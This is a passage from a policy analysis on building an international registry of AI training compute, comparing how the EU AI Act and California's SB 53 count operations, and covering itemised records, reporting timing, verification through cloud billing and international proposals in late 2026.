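This works well for catching models that SB 53 might cover. The EU and California totals in case 1 differ by about 16%, while the thresholds differ tenfold, so a model that might exceed 10^26 under any plausible reading of SB 53 would almost certainly have entered the registry already. That margin would disappear if the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 and the registry followed, so the registry would need an entry threshold independent of the EU's.

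A registry that held only one compute figure per model could mislead governments that count compute differently. If it listed only the total from an EU notification, say 1.1 × 10^26 operations, California would see a model above its threshold of 10^26. It could not tell that 1.5 × 10^25 of those operations were used for synthetic data, which SB 53 probably excludes. Without them, the total would be 9.5 × 10^25, below the threshold.

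### An itemised record

A registry could break the total down by stage, so that each government could add up the stages its own law counts. A breakdown would have added little when the AI Act was drafted because, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pre-training then accounted for 90–99% of training compute. Developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and reasoning training, which the laws treat differently or leave out.

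The table shows the fields such a record would need, filled in for case 1 with operations in units of 10^25.

| Field | Entry for case 1 | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations by stage | Pre-training 7.2, reinforcement learning 2.0, synthetic data 1.5, reward model 0.2, failed experiments 1.0 | The laws count different stages |
| Number format of each stage | 16-bit floating-point throughout | The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations |
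| Estimation method | Architecture method, with a hardware estimate beside it | The methods can put a model on different sides of a threshold |
| Error range | 30% either way for each stage | A threshold may lie inside the range |
| Parent models | The model that wrote the synthetic text, and any model whose weights the developer reused | Reused weights carry their compute with them in the EU |
| Synthetic data | 19 trillion tokens generated, 1.9 trillion kept, all private | Publication and discarded output can change the count |
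| Cumulative total | EU 10.7, California 9.2 without synthetic data | Each total depends on a stated reading of the law |
| Updates | Date and operations of each one | Later training can take a model over a threshold |

If a California court decided that generating synthetic data counts toward the threshold, the state could add the compute for that stage to each entry's total without asking developers to recalculate. If the court excluded discarded output, the record would already show that the developer kept a tenth of the tokens. Regulators could likewise use the recorded number format if the EU's Court of Justice excluded integer operations.

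The record should also include planned operations. SB 53 covers a developer that has started training and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold, so the operations performed so far don't always show whether a developer is covered. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that companies could disclose a frontier run's expected start and end dates, compute and capability level, along with a description of the pre-training data, either publicly or only to trusted parties such as their home governments.

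Itemising does not make the uncertain figures certain. If the errors in the three stages that count in the EU are independent, and each is typically about 30%, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the total is

√((0.3 × 7.2)² + (0.3 × 2.0)² + (0.3 × 1.5)²) ≈ 2.3,

or about 21% of 10.7. If they have a common cause, such as a wrong assumption about utilisation on the same cluster, the error remains 30%. Either way, the range includes 10^26.

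The stages can also be disputed, because the line between synthetic data and reinforcement learning is unclear. The registry could reduce this problem by asking developers for facts instead of labels. For example, it could ask whether they updated the model between rounds of answers, and how many rounds there were. Each government could then classify the work itself.

### Mutual recognition of filings

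Governments could instead keep their own forms and accept each other's. The EU notification for case 1 would give California more information than its own law requires, and sooner, but a California filing would give the EU almost none. On the narrower reading of SB 53, the developer would file nothing about this model, even though its total compute under the EU's counting rules is more than ten times the EU threshold.

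Recognition could therefore be only one-way unless California changed its law. SB 53 allows the state to recognize other rules only for incident reports, and only if those rules are federal.

Mutual recognition of filings can cut duplicate paperwork, but only if each government still decides the model's status under its own law. If California adopted the EU's answer for case 1, the developer would acquire duties that SB 53 probably does not impose. If the EU adopted California's answer, the presumption might not apply to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

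### What a compute record cannot contain

A model's legal status partly depends on facts other than its training compute, including the benchmark results used in an EU rebuttal, the developer revenue that triggers California's heavier duties, and whether the model is general enough for either law to cover it. A registry that began at 10^25 operations would also miss efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3, which the Commission can bring into the top tier only by designation.

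A registry could record each model's legal status in a separate field for each jurisdiction. This would be fairly simple for the EU, because the Commission decides whether to accept a rebuttal or designate a model. The EU field could read "presumed", "rebutted" or "designated", with the date and a reference to the decision.

In California nobody makes such a decision in advance. The developer interprets the statute itself, and a court might disagree years later. For case 1, the field could hold only the developer's own view, "not a frontier model, excluding synthetic data". A cautious lawyer might advise against writing that, because the Attorney General could use it to show that the developer knew about the disputed compute. One remedy would be a rule that good-faith entries are not admissions.

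The registry would also need more than one field per jurisdiction. As case 3 showed, a model and the company that modified it can have different statuses under SB 53. The registry would need a status for each version of a model and another for each company, both dated because revenue changes from year to year. These fields would show the differences between the laws but not remove them.

### Runs, versions and duplicate entries

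If every company that modifies an open-weight model registered the result with its total training compute, the registry would count the original training again with each modified version. Two governments might also enter the same model under different names, or a cloud company might report a training run that its customer had already reported.

A registry would avoid most of this if it gave each training run an identifier and treated a model as a set of linked runs. If the company in case 2 made three parallel versions of its model, the registry would hold four runs, with the three later ones linked to the first. California could add up only the runs behind each version and the EU could add up all four, without having to agree on what counts as one model. If another company modified one of the versions, its run would be a fifth entry, registered under that company's name. A government could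 then compare that run with the original, as the EU's one-third test requires, or look at the second company's own compute, as SB 53 probably does.

The Frontier Model Forum proposes that when several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the developer should report only the best one every six months, judged by benchmarks or the developer's own evaluation. This would save the work of assessing every variant in depth, which would be wasteful. But the registry would lack the data needed to calculate the EU total for parallel versions, and a variant with an unusual and dangerous skill might go unreported because it was not the best on average. Registering the compute of every large run while testing only selected variants would avoid both problems.

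The Forum would count separately trained models as one if the developer combines them and trains the result further, but not if they only work side by side, like a chat model and a safety filter. The Commission's rule on reused weights would usually lead to the same result for the combined model. A registry that linked the training runs would keep the information a government needs to apply a different rule.

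### Burden and changing thresholds

BIS's estimate for its proposed survey comes to about 330 hours a year per company if 15 companies had to respond. An itemised registry might take a company more time to set up, because engineers would have to log compute by stage, but a developer that already notifies the EU needs most of these records anyway.

The number of entries will grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 foundation models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A few hundred structured records are easy to store and compare, but checking each one thoroughly would require far more staff than the 36 people the Commission's evaluation unit had in July 2026. The registry would therefore have to focus its checks on entries near a threshold or with suspicious figures.

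The registry would add a burden for a developer that sells only in California and trains models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, since SB 53 doesn't cover those models. The registry could ask that developer for a one-line notice with a rough total, and require the itemised record only above about 5 × 10^25 operations. The developer in Case 1 would have to provide the itemised record from the start.

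Itemised records would also remain useful after most changes to the thresholds. If the EU moved its threshold to 10^26, regulators could use the registry to identify the affected models immediately. But if a government lowered its threshold below the registry's entry point, it would have to ask developers to reconstruct records of old runs, perhaps without good logs.

The registry could also help governments that want to tie a threshold to the largest known run, since it would show them that run's size. Erben and colleagues warn that such a rule could tempt leading developers to time or shape their disclosures to influence the threshold. Because training typically takes two to six months, they also want regulators to publish the likely range of future thresholds, so that a change does not surprise developers in the middle of a run.

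### When developers should report

Erben and colleagues recommend three notifications for each model. The developer would send the first when it commits its chips to the training run, a more detailed one when training ends, and the last when it finishes the model.

They base the timing on what a developer knows at each point. Three to twelve months before training, it has a rough idea of the design and the maximum compute available, but its estimate is very uncertain. One to three months before, it knows the architecture and the amount of data. Small-scale experiments two to six weeks before training improve the estimate. Once it commits the chips, it has a final configuration and can predict the total with high confidence. Waiting until training ends would give an exact figure, but too late for a regulator to prepare.

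The study is inconsistent about when the first notification should come. Its summary suggests three to four weeks before training, but its detailed timetable has chips being committed between a few days and two weeks before. Depending on which timing a registry used, governments could get up to four weeks' warning or as little as a few days.

The first filing should be detailed enough for someone else to repeat the calculation. Erben and colleagues ask for the number and type of chips in each phase, the expected utilisation and precision, the assumptions behind the estimate, the shortest and longest planned durations, and the expected completion date. In case 1, the developer could probably give a firm figure for pre-training in that filing, but only a plan for reinforcement learning. Its status under California law might become clear only with the later filings.

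Some developers may update their models continuously instead of training them in separate runs. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty to notify should then begin when a developer commits to a programme of training that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. A registry could also ask for updated totals at regular intervals, much as BIS planned to do.

### Checking the declared compute

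A registry of false figures would be worse than none, because governments would rely on it. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare a developer's hardware-based and architecture-based estimates of training compute with each other and with a third estimate based on energy use. They regard differences of up to twofold as normal and differences of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance.

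This test catches only gross misreporting. If the developer in case 1 reports 9.2 × 10^25 operations from the architecture method, a hardware estimate of 1.8 × 10^26 would still be within the normal range, so the comparison could not show whether the model is above or below 10^26. A developer that falsified both sets of inputs consistently would also pass.

The registry should keep the two estimates separate. Erben and colleagues recommend the geometric mean of the two in one part of the study and the harmonic mean in an annex. If the hardware estimate for case 1 were 1.29 × 10^26, the results would be 1.09 × 10^26 and 1.07 × 10^26. The two averages barely differ here, but reporting only an average would hide that one estimate is below the threshold.

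Cloud companies could provide an independent check because they already measure usage for billing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) calls this "compute accounting" and notes that a customer's total use sets an upper limit on the size of any single job. If the developer in case 1 rented all its chips from one company and used them for nothing else, its bill would reflect about 1.19 × 10^26 operations, including the reward model and the failed experiments. That is more than either legal total, so the bill could not prove that the model exceeds 10^26. A bill for 8 × 10^25 operations, however, would show that no run on those machines passed 10^26.

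A developer can evade this check by splitting its work among several cloud companies, and the check is less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same corporate group. Erben and colleagues also note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' help to get the data. This is where an international registry would be most useful to the EU, provided the United States took part.

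Finding undeclared training runs is a separate task. Governments could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, keep a map of large computing clusters, and protect employees who report violations. They could also look for models that perform far better than their declared compute would suggest, but this would only give them a reason to ask questions, because test scores are an imprecise guide to compute.

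Researchers have designed stricter systems for international agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a system in which companies would declare the large clusters they own and how they use them, and a verifier would check that the declarations were correct and complete. The declarations would include model weights, training data and code. A registry of individual chips is one option for recording ownership. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how an inspector could re-run small segments of a training run from saved checkpoints, using a fraction of the original compute, and check whether the results match the declared run. It estimated that this method was one to five years away.

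Those registries could support a treaty that limits training. They would record chip activity, which is so sensitive that inspectors would have to work in a data centre both sides trust. Reconciling California's and the EU's counts requires only compute totals for each stage, with deeper inspection in disputed cases.

### International proposals in late 2026

Several governments want new international machinery for AI safety, but none is known to have proposed a registry of models or training compute.

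Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed a new AI safety organisation with foreign counterparts by September (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December, he told reporters that a board had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026), which suggests that it was still some way from existing. In the open letter on checking compute claims that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament, also ask EU leaders to back the Canadian plan.

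The leaders of Finland and Norway issued a more specific call on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatories, including Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, but none from the United States or China. The signatories ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

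Such an institution could host a registry, since it would need declarations to verify and a common way to identify models in incident reports. However, the text doesn't mention a registry, and its thresholds are based on capabilities. A record of training operations would help the institution decide which models to test, but test results would have to trigger the meetings.

Smaller agreements have followed the same pattern. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and AI companies pledged in a declaration in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models and share warnings of serious incidents. Three days later, the UK and Norway signed a non-binding statement on model testing, computing infrastructure and international oversight, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026). Neither account mentions a shared record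 of training runs.

The EU renewed its efforts to reach a global agreement after the US midterm elections, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. It hoped that a weaker President Trump and public anger at technology companies would make a deal more likely. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said it was working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Von der Leyen saw an opening in the new Congress but expected progress to take time.

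The US government remains the main obstacle. In September it opposed any push to regulate AI while 20 countries called for stronger oversight at the UN, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) presents the UK's G20 presidency as a chance to agree global safeguards, but only if the United States and China join.

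A registry could begin without the US government, because American companies that sell models in the EU already have to send compute totals to the European Commission. With the companies' consent, the Commission could share those figures with other governments. But the registry would not cover models that a company kept out of the EU market, and the US government would not help check the cloud records behind the figures.
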